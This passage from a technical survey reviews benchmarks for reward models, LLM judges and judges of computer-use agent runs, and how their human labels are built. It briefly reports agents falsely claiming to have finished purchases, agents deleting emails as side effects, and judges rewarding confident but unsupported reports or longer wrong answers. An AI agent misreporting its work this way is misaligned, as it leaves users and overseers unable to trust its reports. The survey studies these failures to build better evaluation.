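These averages hide large differences between domains. The Skywork model scored 98.4% on Focus, 77.6% on Math and 66.3% on precise instruction following. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored much higher on Math (89.8%) but much lower on Focus (80.5%). Training data strongly affects domain scores. Malik and colleagues trained one base model on two different preference datasets. The model trained on the first scored 74.3% on Factuality and 71.3% on Focus, while the model trained on the second scored 62.9% and 93.7%. Their overall scores were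 only about three points apart. Domain scores are therefore a better starting point than the average for choosing a reward model for a particular job.

Published RewardBench 2 scores do not always follow the official rule. *RM-OPD* (2026) uses only the Math and Safety prompts and splits each group of four into three pairs, which puts the chance level back at 50%. Its scores aren't comparable with the ones above.

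### Separating substance from style

People often prefer longer and better formatted answers, and reward models learn this preference from them. A benchmark won't reveal the problem if its right answers are also the more polished ones. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The first correctly explains in one sentence that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and a reward model gave it 4.48. The second only changes "superposition" to "entanglement", which makes it wrong, and it scored 4.47. The third repeats the error but adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and scored highest, at 4.66.

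RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, code, mathematics and safety. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, both right and wrong, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising which answer came from a stronger model. Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o produce each answer in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown such as headings and bullet points. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

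| | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer: concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Right answer: detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Right answer: detailed, with Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

The right answer has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons, and the wrong answer has it in the hard ones. In the normal comparisons, both answers have the same style.

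A reward model that considered only style and always favoured the more elaborate answer would score 100% on the easy comparisons, 0% on the hard ones and about 50% on the normal ones, for an average of about 50%. Random guessing would give the same average, so accuracy on the hard comparisons has to be read separately to detect a strong style bias.

In 2024 the best model by average accuracy, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on the easy comparisons, 74.7% on the normal ones and 46.6% on the hard ones. On hard comparisons in mathematics it scored 28.4%, so it usually preferred a wrong solution if that solution was longer or better formatted. One of the 20 leading models, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, did better on the hard comparisons (69.4%) than on the easy ones (57.5%), which suggests that it favoured shorter, plainer answers.

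Reward models have since become much better at this test. *Skill-RM* reports an average of 92.8% for the newer Skywork model, up from 70.1% for the older one of the same size. Even if the newer model got every easy and normal comparison right, that average requires at least 78% accuracy on the hard ones. The best current reward models therefore show much less of the style bias that RM-Bench measures.

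Prompted judges can have an advantage on RM-Bench because a judge that reads both answers can notice that they differ by a single word and focus on that word, while a reward model scores each answer without seeing the other. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) therefore cautions against comparing its judge's pairwise scores directly with those of reward models.

The three benchmarks rank reward models similarly, at least when one team trained all the models. Across 17 models that Malik and colleagues trained, scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.97 with scores on the first RewardBench and 0.96 with scores on RM-Bench. The correlation with a set of human votes from another benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, was lower, at 0.89. For models from other developers, scores on the two versions of RewardBench were less closely correlated. Malik and colleagues suggest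 that some of those developers had optimised for the first version.

### Longer answers, individual users and other languages

Knowing what is wrong with a long answer can be more useful than knowing that another answer is better, but a judge can pick the better of two answers without saying what is wrong with the other. *JuICE* (2026) tests whether judges can find cultural and linguistic errors in stories, ideas and advice written for readers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. One story uses the scent of jasmine to make an Indonesian city seem pleasant, although Indonesian readers associate the scent with funerals and ceremonies.

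The benchmark has 1,050 answers with 7,470 marked errors. Two native speakers and two language models looked for errors in each answer, and the dataset includes only errors that all their human reviewers agreed on. Judges are scored by F1, the harmonic mean of their precision and recall in marking these errors. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 46% precision, 55% recall and an F1 of 0.51. No judge found more than 48% of the errors that human annotators had spotted. Some of this difficulty comes from the subject, so the results don't show how well judges find factual or logical errors in long answers.

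*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can tell which of two good answers suits a particular user. Its questions, about art, lifestyle and society, come from a dataset that also records what each user wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer meant to meet those wishes and one meant not to. Human annotators rated both answers in all 2,830 pairs. On a five-point scale for meeting the user's wishes, the answers written to meet them averaged about 4.9 and the others about 1.5.

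The best judge, again Gemini 3 Flash, was right on about 75% of the pairs. But in the main test, Ma and colleagues gave the judges no information about the user, because most reward models have not been trained to use it. The judges therefore cannot know what a particular user wants, and can beat chance only when the user wants what most people want or when the chosen answer is better in other ways. On the questions about society, for example, human raters found the chosen answers more helpful, with an average rating of 4.97 against 4.30 for the rejected ones. The 75% therefore mainly measures how well general quality predicts personal fit.

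*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compares judges with human preferences in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. Annotators looked at 2,205 pairs of answers and, for each of five criteria, chose one answer or declared a tie. The best of the twelve judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with them 68.8% of the time, barely better than the 66.0% for a baseline that always gives the most common label for the language and criterion. The baseline does well because ties are so common, making up 95% of the safety labels, for example. Judges declare ties far less often than people do. On macro-F1, which gives the three possible verdicts equal weight, Gemini scores 49.4 and the baseline 28.3.

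All twelve judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better. It's unclear how much better, because a single annotator labelled each pair before a reviewer checked it, so there is no measure of how often two people would have agreed. Of the seven languages, the judges agreed with the labels most often in Hindi. This doesn't establish that the language itself caused the differences, because the English set has different tasks and older answers, and each of the other sets has at most 20 instructions.

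Other multilingual benchmarks cover more languages in less detail. Mikhailov and colleagues list M-RewardBench, with 2,869 translated RewardBench pairs in each of 23 languages, and MENLO, with 6,423 pairs in 47 language varieties.

### Pairs with a known right answer

People often struggle to judge difficult technical answers. They may favour a longer or more plausible-sounding answer over a correct one, and a benchmark built on their preferences would then penalise a judge for choosing correctly. Tan and colleagues avoid this in JudgeBench by starting from questions with known answers. The benchmark has 154 pairs of answers on university-level knowledge, 98 on reasoning puzzles, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming.

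To build the pairs, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question several times. They kept the questions it answered both correctly and incorrectly, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. The answers in a pair have a similar style because the same model wrote both. GPT-4o was inconsistent on these questions, so the wrong answers are often hard to recognise.

Matching answers to the key introduced errors, because the automatic check sometimes rejected a correct answer for its format. A pair built on such a mistake would have two correct answers, and a judge could choose the one labeled correct by noticing the other's odd format. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model, GPT-4o mini, extract and check each answer, and discarded cases where it disagreed with the automatic check. Malik and colleagues had the same concern about the mathematics items in RewardBench 2, so they verified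 each one by hand.

Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so JudgeBench shows each judge every pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. The judge gets credit if it picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. If it picks a different answer when the order changes, the verdict counts as wrong. This rule is stricter than those of other benchmarks. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), which tests judges on legal questions, also uses both orders but averages the two results. Ma and colleagues use one random order per pair.

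The table shows the rule's effect. The last column uses an invented judge that is right in both orders on 60% of pairs and wrong in both on 10%. On the other 30%, its verdict depends on the order.

| Scoring rule | Flips a coin each time | Always picks the first answer | Partly swayed by order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random order | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Both orders, averaged | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Both orders must agree | 25% | 0% | 60% |

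GPT-4o scored 50.9% on JudgeBench with a simple prompt and 56.6% with a prompt that told it to write its own answer first. A judge that flipped a coin, then flipped again when the order of the answers changed, would score only 25%, so GPT-4o did show some ability to tell right from wrong. Tan and colleagues describe the 50.9% result as no better than random guessing, which is true in comparison with a judge that picks an answer at random and sticks to it when the order changes.

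The rule also complicates comparisons between judges and reward models. A reward model that scores each answer separately gives the same verdict in either order, so its chance level is 50% and inconsistency can't lower its score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the best reward model in the 2024 tests both scored 64.3%. Claude's score leaves out the pairs it judged correctly in only one order, while the reward model's score includes every lucky guess, so Claude was probably better at recognising correct answers.

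Scores have risen considerably. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, reached 80.9% in the tests by Tan and colleagues. *Skill-RM* reports 85.2% with Qwen3.5-122B, a model released in 2026, and 80.0% for the newer Skywork reward model, whose predecessor scored 62.3%. These figures come from June 2026, and stronger general models have appeared since. As with RewardBench 2, papers don't all use the same items. *RM-OPD* reports 163 pairs, which matches the combined number of mathematics and programming pairs in the main set and a second set of 270 pairs whose answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

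The second set shows that a judge's score depends on which model wrote the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on the pairs from GPT-4o but 44.8% on its own. A model that can't reliably answer a question also has trouble recognising which of its answers is right. JudgeBench is therefore somewhat unfair to GPT-4o, and a model used to judge its own answers will probably do worse than its score on other models' answers suggests.

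Tan and colleagues also had four models answer the questions themselves. Overall, GPT-4o judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly and solved 54.6% of the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B were about equally good at both, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was seven points better at judging. Within subjects, GPT-4o was better at judging mathematics than at solving it (75.0% against 58.9%) but worse at judging code than at writing it (59.5% against 73.8%). The similar overall scores suggest that a judge often works out the answer and then picks the response that matches. If so, much of the improvement on JudgeBench may come from models getting better at the questions, and it may not carry over to tasks that a judge can't check by solving them again.

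### Finding the first wrong step

A label based on the final answer doesn't show whether the reasoning is correct. Two mistakes may cancel out, or a solution may reach the right number by an invalid argument, and a verifier that checks only the answer would accept the solution in either case. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often such errors occur. Mathematicians examined solutions by twelve language models to problems from four existing datasets. Among solutions with a correct final answer, they found an error in 3.5% for grade-school problems (GSM8K), 18.8% for competition problems (MATH), and 32.2% and 51.8% for two sets of olympiad-level problems.

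ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions, each divided into steps numbered from zero. The judge reads the problem and the solution and must give the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is no error. An error can be a wrong calculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a missing justification. The judge does not have to assess later steps, because it is often unclear whether they count as correct, for example when a step applies a valid rule to a wrong number.

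One of the problems is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution, by a small Qwen model, goes as follows:

- **Step 0:** The cosine function repeats every 360°.
- **Step 1:** 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- **Step 2:** Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos (180° − θ), and cos 208° = cos (−28°).
- **Step 3:** Cosine is an even function, so cos (−28°) = cos 28°.

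Step 2 is wrong, because cos (180° − θ) equals −cos θ. The correct identity is cos θ = cos (360° − θ), which gives cos 208° = cos 152° and n = 152. Step 3 is true in itself, but it uses the wrong angle and gives n = 28.

The label is 2, so only a judge that answers 2 gets credit. A judge that answers 3 has correctly concluded that the solution is flawed, but it scores no better on this item than one that answers −1 and accepts the solution. This makes ProcessBench stricter than a test of whether a judge accepts or rejects the whole solution.

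Zheng and colleagues score a judge by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. They call this F1, although it isn't the usual combination of precision and recall. If a judge finds the first error in 60% of flawed solutions and passes 90% of correct ones, its F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 72%. A judge that accepts every solution is right about all the correct ones and none of the flawed ones, so its F1 is zero. A seven-step solution has eight possible answers (one for each step, plus "no error"), so a judge that guesses evenly among them would be right 12.5% of the time.

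The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had to pass an examination, but even they hesitated over the harder problems until Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three annotators first examined each solution. If they disagreed, others joined until three gave the same answer, up to a total of five annotators. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed.

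Annotators often disagreed even about the solutions that remained. In the hardest set, the first three annotators all agreed on 80% of the correct solutions but only 48% of the flawed ones. Experts evidently find it harder to agree on where an argument first goes wrong than on whether it is sound. ProcessBench leaves out the most disputed solutions, so a judge's score on it probably overstates how well the judge would do on all the solutions these models produce.

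Zheng and colleagues tested two types of judge. Process reward models give each step a score or a verdict, and their answer is the first step they mark as wrong. Critics are general language models prompted to check the solution step by step. Most of the process reward models did poorly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and they did worse than the critics. The strongest open critic, QwQ-32B-Preview, did about as well as GPT-4o but worse than o1-mini, an early reasoning model.

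The training labels are a likely reason for the weak results. For Math-Shepherd, one of the models tested, each step's label came from an estimate of how often a model continuing from that step reached the correct answer, not from human judgment. On hard problems, where many correct answers follow from flawed reasoning, this method will label some wrong steps as good. A reward model that Zheng and colleagues trained on the human labels in PRM800K did better than the existing ones.

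More recent results also favour detailed step labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on large-scale step-level data, had the best overall result on ProcessBench. A model trained on automatically generated "pseudo-labels" had a very low F1.

Later benchmarks for step-level reward models include PRMBench (2025), which Malik and colleagues list along with two for reasoning about images. Graders of mathematical proofs have to check the steps, because a proof often has no final answer to compare with a key. They have to find any gap in the argument, including a missing case or an unjustified claim.

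### How agent trajectories differ

The items in these benchmarks are short. In RM-Bench, even the long answers to mathematics problems average about 720 tokens, and the average solution in ProcessBench has fewer than nine steps. An agent's run, by contrast, can contain dozens of screens, and the one that decides the outcome may come early. The 27 judges that Sun and colleagues tested on OSReward received only the last five states by default, along with the agent's reasoning and actions. Judging a run therefore involves deciding what to show the judge, which is rarely an issue with short answers.

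A written solution also contains everything the judge has to assess, including any wrong step. In the cereal task, success depended on whether the shop had received an order, which the judge had to infer from the screenshots and the agent's actions. Judges seem to solve the problems on JudgeBench independently, but doing so would not have helped here, because knowing how to buy the cereal doesn't show whether the agent bought it.

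The agent's own account can also mislead the judge. A judge can check the argument for a wrong answer in JudgeBench, even a persuasive one, but it cannot confirm from an agent's report alone that the agent completed a purchase. A judge that has learned to reward clear, confident explanations may accept the report anyway, as happened with the Cocoa Puffs.

The scoring rules don't transfer easily to agents either. Every pair in JudgeBench includes a correct answer, but two runs of an agent may both fail. A mathematical argument fails at its first wrong step, while an agent can click on the wrong product, notice the mistake and go back. Step labels for agents therefore need different definitions, and annotators who label outcomes must be able to reconstruct what happened in the environment.

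## How human-labelled trajectory datasets are built

A judge's score against human labels depends on which runs people labelled and what rules they followed. AgentRewardBench, CUARewardBench, CUAVerifierBench and OSReward all pair recorded runs with human verdicts, but they differ at almost every stage of construction. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by testing judges that can inspect the environment after a run, for example by opening the file the agent edited. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds human labels for every step of each run, based on a list of subgoals.

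| Dataset | Size | Tasks | Agents | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewardBench | 1,302 runs | Five web benchmarks | Four models in one agent framework | Success, side effects, repetition |
| CUARewardBench | 272 runs, 346 single steps | OSWorld (desktop software) | Seven agents | Success of runs, correctness of steps |
| CUAVerifierBench | 140 internal and 106 external runs | Two web benchmarks | One agent, Fara-7B | Outcome and process |
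| OSReward | 1,019 runs | Mostly new, on four platforms | Four model families | Success, error types, quality of successful runs |
| AJ-Bench | 516 runs on 155 tasks | Four benchmarks for search, data systems and office software | Many | Success |
| OSWorld-Pro | 67,264 labels on 305 tasks | New, on Linux desktops | Recorded runs by existing models | Progress on 2,814 subgoals |

### Choosing the tasks

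The easiest way to get tasks is to take them from existing benchmarks. Lù and colleagues built AgentRewardBench from 100 tasks each from WebArena, VisualWebArena and WorkArena++, 33 from AssistantBench and 18 from WorkArena. The two WorkArena benchmarks test office workflows on a commercial platform, and AssistantBench has the agent research questions on the live web. For WebArena, they grouped the tasks by website and by the kind of script that grades them, then drew up to eight from each group. Rare kinds of task therefore make up a larger share of AgentRewardBench than of WebArena, so a judge's average on one is not an estimate of its average on the other.

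Reused tasks come with their original scripts, so Lù and colleagues could compare scripts, judges and experts on the same runs. But reused tasks also keep any ambiguity in the original instructions. If an instruction has two reasonable readings, a judge can lose points for choosing a different one from the annotator.

To avoid this, Sun and colleagues had annotators explore the software first and then write instructions that it could support. Other annotators screened each draft and removed the ambiguous and unanswerable ones, which left about 800 of about 1,500 candidates. The set deliberately includes open-ended tasks that no script could check, because developers most need a judge for these. For web tasks, the team drew on existing pools of instructions, but people vetted every instruction that entered the benchmark.

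A judge that investigates for itself needs facts that stay the same, so Shi and colleagues also excluded search topics such as shopping and travel, where prices and links change quickly. They removed office tasks with unstable pop-up windows or subjective instructions. These exclusions make their results easier to reproduce, but the results provide little evidence about judging an agent that books flights.

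### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

*CUARewardBench* uses OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and GIMP. The paper used runs from ten agent configurations (seven agents, some with several step limits) to filter the tasks, dropping those that no configuration solved and those that eight or more solved. Only 72.3% of the tasks had been solved by any agent, so the first rule removed more than a quarter of them.

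The reason for this filter is that a judge can score well on very easy or very hard tasks without reading the run. If every agent fails a task, rejecting every run is correct, and a model that can roughly tell which tasks are hard can guess this from the instruction. The outcome is harder to guess from the instruction when a task is of medium difficulty.

The remaining runs no longer resemble a full pass through the benchmark, so error rates measured on them are poor inputs for correcting an agent's overall score. The bias probably makes judges look more lenient than they would be on the full benchmark, since Li found that judges accept failures more often on tasks that another agent solved than on tasks that both agents failed. This is acceptable for comparing judges, but not for estimating how often a judge will err in use.

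CUARewardBench also excludes tasks that OSWorld marks as infeasible, such as those that require a feature the program doesn't have. An agent should report that such a task can't be done, and one that falsely claims to have completed it is a good test of a judge. Wang and colleagues kept infeasible subgoals to see how agents respond to them, and about 15% of their feasibility labels are "no".

### Running the agents

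AgentRewardBench consists of new agent runs on 351 existing tasks. Lù and colleagues ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL on all of them. They did not run Llama 3.3 on VisualWebArena because it cannot read images, and it timed out on two other tasks, which leaves 1,302 runs in total. All four models used the same software, input limits and set of actions. Differences between their runs therefore come from the models, but the dataset contains only one style of agent.

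CUARewardBench reuses runs that others had published, from both single models and frameworks that combine several components, with OSWorld success rates from 25.9% to 50.8%. This variety matters because a judge may have learned the habits of one kind of agent. Rosset and colleagues took all 246 runs in CUAVerifierBench from Fara-7B, Microsoft's small web agent, so the dataset can't show how a judge's errors vary between agents.

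Sun and colleagues ran each instruction with one to three agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models. They argue against reusing published runs because those runs reflect the agent and step limit that produced them, their labels may come from faulty scripts, and some of their instructions are too vague to allow a definite verdict.

People relabelled every run in CUARewardBench, so the argument about labels has little force against it. The argument about instructions still applies, because relabelling doesn't make a vague task clear. CUARewardBench and the office part of AJ-Bench also reuse runs from the same public OSWorld collection, so similar results on the two are weaker evidence than they would be if the runs came from separate collections. Another drawback of reusing public runs is that models tested as judges may have seen them in training.

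Collecting fresh runs takes a lot of work, however. For OSReward, Sun and colleagues had to build and maintain a pool of browsers, Windows and Ubuntu machines and an Android emulator, and fill them with realistic files, messages and accounts. They added this content because an agent on an empty machine has few chances to make realistic mistakes, such as texting the wrong person when a phone has several similar contacts.

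AJ-Bench needs one more step because its judge inspects the environment, which must be in the state the agent left it in. For the office and data tasks, Shi and colleagues replay the agent's recorded actions in a new copy of the environment, where the judge can then query the database or open the document. Replay only works if the same actions always lead to the same result, so they excluded tasks with unpredictable pop-ups.

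### Removing broken runs

Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the agent: a website may block automated visitors, the network may drop, or the emulator may freeze. Sun and colleagues discarded runs with persistent problems of this kind before labelling, which left 1,128 runs. They kept runs in which the agent got past a temporary block. The filter saves labour and means that a failure label usually reflects a mistake by the agent. But developers who use a judge on live websites will encounter blocked runs, and OSReward contains too few to show how the judge would handle them.

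Lù and colleagues kept runs that hit the step limit in AgentRewardBench. Rosset and colleagues counted 707 such runs among the 1,302 in the dataset. Experts had labelled 663 of them as failures, which is 70% of all the failures in the dataset. Of the 595 runs in which the agent stopped by itself, 312 were successes.

A judge that accepted every run in which the agent stopped on its own and rejected every run that the limit cut off would agree with the experts 75% of the time, with 88% recall and 52% precision. An accuracy of 75% on this dataset therefore does not show that a judge understood the tasks. The 283 failures in which the agent stopped on its own are the more informative test.

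CUARewardBench includes only runs of fewer than 25 steps, mainly to limit the cost of labelling. OSReward includes runs of up to 100 steps, where the event that decides the outcome is more likely to happen long before the final screen.

### What the labelling guide has to decide

The guide for AgentRewardBench is short. For each run, the expert answers whether the actions achieved the goal, whether unnecessary actions could have had unintended side effects, and whether the agent got stuck in a loop. The other guides contain more rules, which make labels more consistent but also build in the developers' opinions about what users want. The same run can get different labels as a result:

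| Run | AgentRewardBench | CUARewardBench | CUAVerifierBench | OSReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads an email as asked, then deletes it | Success, with a side effect | Failure | Outcome failure, some process credit | Success, with the lowest alignment rating |
| Gives a correct answer from memory without checking it | Left to the expert | Success if the final state is right | Outcome failure | Failure |
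| Finds the right product, then reports a login wall | Failure | Failure | Outcome failure, full process credit | Failure, unless the filter removes it first |

None of the answers in the first row is a mistake. In *CUARewardBench*, a run fails if it leaves a harmful change that somebody would have to undo, but harmless extra clicks don't count against it. Sun and colleagues record harm separately from success. Training an agent only on OSReward's success verdict would therefore reward the deletion, while training it on CUARewardBench's standard would not.

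**Correct but unverified answers.** Suppose a user asks what year a museum opened, and the agent gives the right year without visiting any page. Sun and colleagues' annotators mark this run as a failure because their guide requires the agent to find or check its answer in the environment. The judges they test get the same rule in their prompt, so annotators and judges at least apply the same standard.

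The rule is sensible for training data, because rewarding a correct guess encourages guessing, and the next guess may be wrong. It is harder to defend for a label supposed to record only whether the user's goal was met. The user did get the right year, and a script that compared it with a stored answer would pass the run. OSReward's success label therefore depends partly on how the agent reached the answer. When a judge built to its standard disagrees with a benchmark's script, this rule may be the only reason.

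Rosset and colleagues have a similar rule. A claim with no support in the screenshots fails, and so does an answer based on an incomplete search. Their example is an agent that names the highest-ranked hockey team in the Western Conference after checking only one of its two divisions. The agent doesn't have to explain its evidence, though. If a user asks for female cardiologists and the photographs on the page support the agent's choice, the run passes even if the agent never mentions the doctors' sex.

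People find this rule hard to apply. One annotator accepted an agent's list of services at several parcel shops because the services sounded normal, then noticed that none of them appeared in any screenshot.

Rosset and colleagues define a successful outcome as one that a reasonable user would consider done. They assume this user would accept an agent rounding $5.95 to $6, or booking a table through OpenTable when the request mentioned Resy, but would object to an unrequested warranty. The restaurant example is debatable, since a user who names a booking site may have a reason. CUAVerifierBench would count a judge as wrong for rejecting that run based on a literal reading of the request.

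### A login wall, worked through

The dispute about login walls is partly about blame, which is why Rosset and colleagues give such a run the separate outcome and process labels described earlier. They divide the causes of failure into two kinds:

- **Uncontrollable:** a CAPTCHA, a login wall when the agent has no password, a discontinued product, a sold-out date, or a search with no matching results.
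- **Controllable:** choosing the wrong product, faulty reasoning, claiming something that didn't happen, skipping a required step, or giving up after one failed attempt.

Controllable and uncontrollable failures can both cause an outcome failure, but only controllable failures reduce the process score. To calculate this score, a model writes a rubric, a list of criteria with a maximum number of points for each. The process score is the share of the available points that the agent earns, counting only the criteria that apply. For example, the criterion "if no kettle meets the requirements, say so" counts only when no kettle meets them.

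Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest black kettle with at least four stars, but the shop requires a login to add anything to the cart. The table shows three versions of the run, with invented point values. In the first, the agent finds the right kettle and reports that the login blocked the purchase. In the second, it finds the right kettle but claims to have bought it. In the third, it picks the wrong kettle and reports that the login blocked the purchase.

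| Criterion | Points available | Right kettle, reports the wall | Right kettle, claims a purchase | Wrong kettle, reports the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cheapest kettle that qualifies | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Put it in the cart | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Place the order | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| **Process score** | **10** | **1.0** | **0.4** | **0.6** |
| **Outcome** | | **Failure** | **Failure** | **Failure** |

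All three runs get the same outcome label because no kettle was bought in any of them, but the process score separates them. Rosset and colleagues use a threshold of 0.8 to turn scores into verdicts, and only the first run passes it.

In the third run, the agent loses points for the wrong kettle only once. Rosset and colleagues grade each criterion on whether the agent acted reasonably given what it had at that point, so that one early mistake doesn't lower every later score. The agent also earns full points for steps it was blocked from carrying out. Leaving those steps out of the calculation would give the third run 0 out of 4. Crediting them is generous to an agent that made a serious mistake before it was blocked.

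The score depends heavily on the rubric. Rosset and colleagues describe a task to find a concert in Nashville and songs by the performers. An early rubric gave points for ticket prices and web links, which the user hadn't requested, and the run scored 5 out of 9. Without those criteria, the same run scored 5 out of 6, which is above the threshold.

Agents that stop when blocked are still hard to score. An agent gets full credit for clearly reporting the block, even if it tried no alternative, but loses points for giving up after one failed attempt. Annotators have to decide which description fits. If the agent instead buys the kettle from another acceptable shop, the outcome is a success.

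The simpler OSReward guide counts any run that ends at a persistent login wall as a failure. This rule is right for estimating how often users get what they asked for, but it is less useful as a training reward because it gives the careful agent and the dishonest one the same score. Wang and colleagues come closest to excusing the agent. Their main score is the share of tasks in which an agent completes every subgoal that annotators considered feasible, so the first run would count as complete if annotators marked the cart and the order as infeasible.

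### Labelling steps and quality

Most verdicts on steps are harder to define than verdicts on outcomes, because many clicks make little difference. *CUARewardBench* addresses this by labelling only key actions. Write p(success | state) for the probability that the run will succeed from a given state, and p(action | state) for the probability that an agent would choose the action there. The change an action makes is

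Δ = p(success | state after the action) − p(success | state before it)

A key good action has a large positive Δ and a low p(action | state), so it helps a lot but is not the obvious choice. A key bad action has a large negative Δ and a high p(action | state), so it does serious damage but looks reasonable. Ending the cereal run at the cart is a key bad action because it is a natural mistake that drops the chance of success to zero.

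The formulas describe what annotators should look for, but the annotators assigned labels by judgement rather than by restarting the agent many times to measure probabilities. They largely left out redundant actions, whose Δ is near zero, because these do less harm and are hard to identify reliably. They chose 182 good and 164 bad actions, including some bad ones from successful runs and some good ones from failed runs, so a judge can't rely only on its verdict on the whole run. But the dataset has little more than one labelled action per run, so it doesn't show how well a judge handles ordinary steps.

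Wang and colleagues labelled every step instead. A language model first divided each task into subgoals, about nine on average, and people corrected the list. The researchers kept only tasks in which each subgoal depends on earlier ones. For each step, annotators recorded which subgoal it targeted, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress towards it and whether the step completed it. The whole effort took more than 5,000 person-hours, or about 16 hours per task. Labelling and reviewing for OSReward took about 43 minutes per run, even with three annotators on each.

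Rating finished runs takes less work and still records more than pass or fail. OSReward-Multi consists of the 440 successful runs in OSReward, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1 for efficiency and for alignment, meaning that the agent did nothing beyond what the user wanted. An agent that puts an unwanted item in the cart and then removes it gets 0.5 for alignment. The ratings vary little, with 380 runs at 1 and 59 at 0.5. Sun and colleagues removed the only run that scored 0, as a safety concern. The set therefore can't be used to test whether a judge notices lasting harm in an otherwise successful run, which is arguably the most important use of such a rating.

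For each failed run, the annotators recorded one or more types of error: planning, action, perception or memory. They tagged 86% of the failures with a planning or reasoning error.

### Who labels, and what they see

Six researchers who worked on web agents annotated AgentRewardBench. They saw the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and could open the environment when the screenshots weren't enough. Opening the environment is valuable because a screenshot may not show whether a setting was saved, but annotators can't do this for runs on live websites that have since changed.

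Sun and colleagues had six computer science graduate students try out the software before labelling runs. The students had to read each run in full and write down the reasons for their verdict, which discouraged snap judgements and let reviewers examine their reasoning. Wang and colleagues hired 25 annotators and reviewers in five countries through a contractor. They banned the use of language models, because otherwise the benchmark could end up comparing judges with another model instead of with people. To detect violations, they looked for signs such as repetitive answers and implausible working times.

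AJ-Bench is only partly human-labelled. For 156 of its search runs, annotators wrote a rubric for each answer and labelled every criterion. For the 229 data-system runs and 104 office runs, people checked labels that scripts had assigned, which catches many errors but may miss some that a person labelling from scratch would have noticed. Six language models labelled the remaining 27 runs by majority vote. One of them, GPT-5, is also among the judges that Shi and colleagues tested, so it had a small advantage on those runs.

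The external part of CUAVerifierBench has the most unusual labelling procedure. After ten practice runs, at least two annotators judged each of the 106 runs in two stages. First they saw the task, the run and the rubric without scores, and judged the outcome and the process. Then they saw the verdict and scores from Rosset and colleagues' own judge, the Universal Verifier, and recorded whether they agreed.

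The published error rates imply that the second stage reduced the number of runs counted as successes from 29 to 17, out of 106. Some of the label changes were clearly corrections. In one run, the agent found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user, and the annotator noticed only after reading the verifier's explanation. In another, the agent applied all the right filters for a used Porsche but overlooked a cheaper car in the results.

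Other annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation, and the design can't separate the two effects. Rosset and colleagues use the second-stage labels as the reference when they compare their verifier with its competitors, so the reference partly reflects their own verifier's verdicts. First-stage labels are safer for that comparison, but they aren't fully independent either, because the verifier generated the rubric.

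The annotators were from outside Microsoft, but Browserbase, the company that managed them, was involved in the project. It describes the verifier paper as its first with Microsoft Research and offers a grading tool based on the verifier. Rosset and colleagues' own experts labelled the 140 runs in the internal part, and the team then used those runs to improve the verifier over dozens of experiments. The verifier's score on the internal part is therefore partly a score on its own development data.

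### Settling disagreements

In AgentRewardBench, most runs have only one annotator. A second person labelled GPT-4o's runs on WebArena, and the two agreed on success 89.3% of the time. The experts discussed unclear cases until they reached a verdict. Using one annotator for most runs made it practical to label more than a thousand of them, but if an annotator was confident and wrong, the mistake would usually go unnoticed.

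For OSReward, three annotators labelled each run independently. They agreed unanimously on 75% of the 1,128 runs, and two senior reviewers examined and decided the other 282 together. Sun and colleagues chose joint review over a majority vote so that no final verdict would rest on a single reader. But nobody routinely reviewed the unanimous verdicts, so a mistake made by all three annotators could go uncorrected. During the review, 109 runs with remaining quality problems were also discarded. If some of these were unclear rather than broken, the final set is easier to judge than the original runs.

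In CUAVerifierBench, the annotators' majority vote decides the outcome label, and a third annotator breaks ties. The process label depends on the median of the annotators' scores, so a small difference in scores can reverse it. Scores of 0.75 and 0.85 have a median of 0.80 and the run passes, but scores of 0.74 and 0.84 have a median of 0.79 and it fails.

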